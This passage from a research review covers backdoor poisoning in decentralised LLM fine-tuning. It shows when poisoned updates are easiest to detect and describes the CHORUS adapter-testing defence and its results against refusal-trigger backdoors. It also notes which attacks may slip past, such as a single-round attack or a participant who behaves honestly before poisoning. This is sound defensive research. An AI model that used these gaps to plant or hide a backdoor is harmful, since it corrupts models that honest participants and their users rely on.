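The signal rose quickly in the early rounds, peaked and then declined over a long period. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model makes large errors on poisoned examples at first, so those examples produce large changes to its weights. Once it has learned the backdoor, it makes few errors on them, and participants with poisoned data send updates much like everyone else's. The decline therefore does not mean that the model has forgotten the backdoor.

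Wei and colleagues measured poisoned updates in small image models and found that they did not shrink in this way, probably because the attack used no trigger. With a trigger, the model can learn one answer for inputs that contain it and another for those that don't, so the poisoned data stops conflicting with the rest of the training data.

A server that filters updates has the best chance of spotting poisoned data near the signal's peak, and a weak signal later does not mean the model is clean. The peak came earlier when more participants held poisoned data. It was highest when about half of them did, partly because the measure becomes unreliable when few clean participants remain for comparison. A real server could not calculate this measure without knowing whose data was poisoned.

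These three phases describe unscaled poisoning that continues in every round. A single-shot attacker's signal appears in only one round, whether or not the backdoor remains afterward. If the server misses the attack in that round, it cannot detect it later from the attacker's updates. Zhao and colleagues did not test this case.

### Defending peer-to-peer fine-tuning

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) introduce CHORUS, a peer-to-peer defence for language models, in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*. CHORUS resembles ARGUS, and some of the same researchers worked on both. Each participant keeps the original model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Participants exchange adapters with their neighbours instead of whole models.

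CHORUS gives each adapter two tests. In the first, a neighbour shows the adapter an example in which a request containing an unusual word is refused, then makes another request containing that word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one, even if the word is not the attacker's trigger. The neighbours compare scores and decide by majority vote whether the adapter fails.

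In the second test, the neighbours collect phrases that the adapter tends to repeat, then measure how much an example containing each phrase raises the adapter's probability of producing it. An example containing a refusal makes a clean adapter much more likely to produce that refusal, but has little effect on a backdoored adapter because it has already memorised the attacker's refusal. Neighbours reject an adapter that fails either test.

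The main experiments had 16 participants, each with three neighbours, and lasted 24 rounds. One attacker planted a backdoor that made models refuse any request containing the trigger. The table shows how often the backdoor worked in the attacker's neighbours and the share of honest adapters that CHORUS wrongly rejected. AlignIns is an older defence that looks for adapters whose weights differ from those of the others.

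| Model and training data | No defence | AlignIns | CHORUS | Honest adapters CHORUS rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

CHORUS rejected every poisoned adapter in these tests, but it made training take three to four times as long, and it requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest. AlignIns sharply reduced the attack success rate in three of the four settings but rejected more than a third of honest adapters. Because both tests measure refusals, the results may not extend to backdoors that make a model do something other than refuse.

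Biswas and colleagues also tested two and three attackers, an attacker that averaged in its neighbours' adapters to look more normal, and one that trained to pass the first test. All of these attackers sent poisoned adapters in every round, so the experiments did not directly test a single-round attack.

The CHORUS experiments suggest that one unscaled poisoned adapter would have little effect. Without a defence, the backdoor hardly appeared in honest participants' models for the first ten to twelve rounds, even though the attacker sent a poisoned adapter every round. The attacker's own adapter already failed the first test in round 1, so the delay probably wasn't just the time it took to learn the backdoor. When CHORUS used only the first test, about 10% of poisoned adapters got through, but the backdoor worked no more often than with both tests. The researchers did not try scaling up an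 adapter, which might overcome the dilution.

CHORUS might also be somewhat less reliable against an attacker who acts only once, because its second test collects phrases over many rounds and missed poisoned adapters in the first few. If the attacker had behaved honestly until the poisoned round, the neighbours would have only one round's evidence of its memorised refusal, among phrases collected from its earlier adapters. The first test should still help against a newly poisoned adapter, since it works from the first round and was most sensitive early in the attack. The average score for the attacker's adapter was 93% in round 3 but 47% in round 24, because the more firmly the adapter had memorised the backdoor, the less an example changed its behaviour.

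As in ARGUS, participants eject a neighbour only after repeated rejections. In the tests with one, two and three attackers, they ejected the attackers by round 5, but a one-time attacker would not be ejected.

In some decentralised training, participants exchange only text. As in Google's newer keyboard system, they send no weight updates, so an attacker has no update to scale up. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies this setting with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which participants generate answers to prompts and share them for everyone to learn from. A malicious participant can poison the training by writing harmful answers. The paper's two defences stopped up to 100% of these attacks, but not an attack that slows training down with very long answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when one trusted organisation generates all the answers, GRPO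 also has no human preference ratings for an attacker to corrupt.
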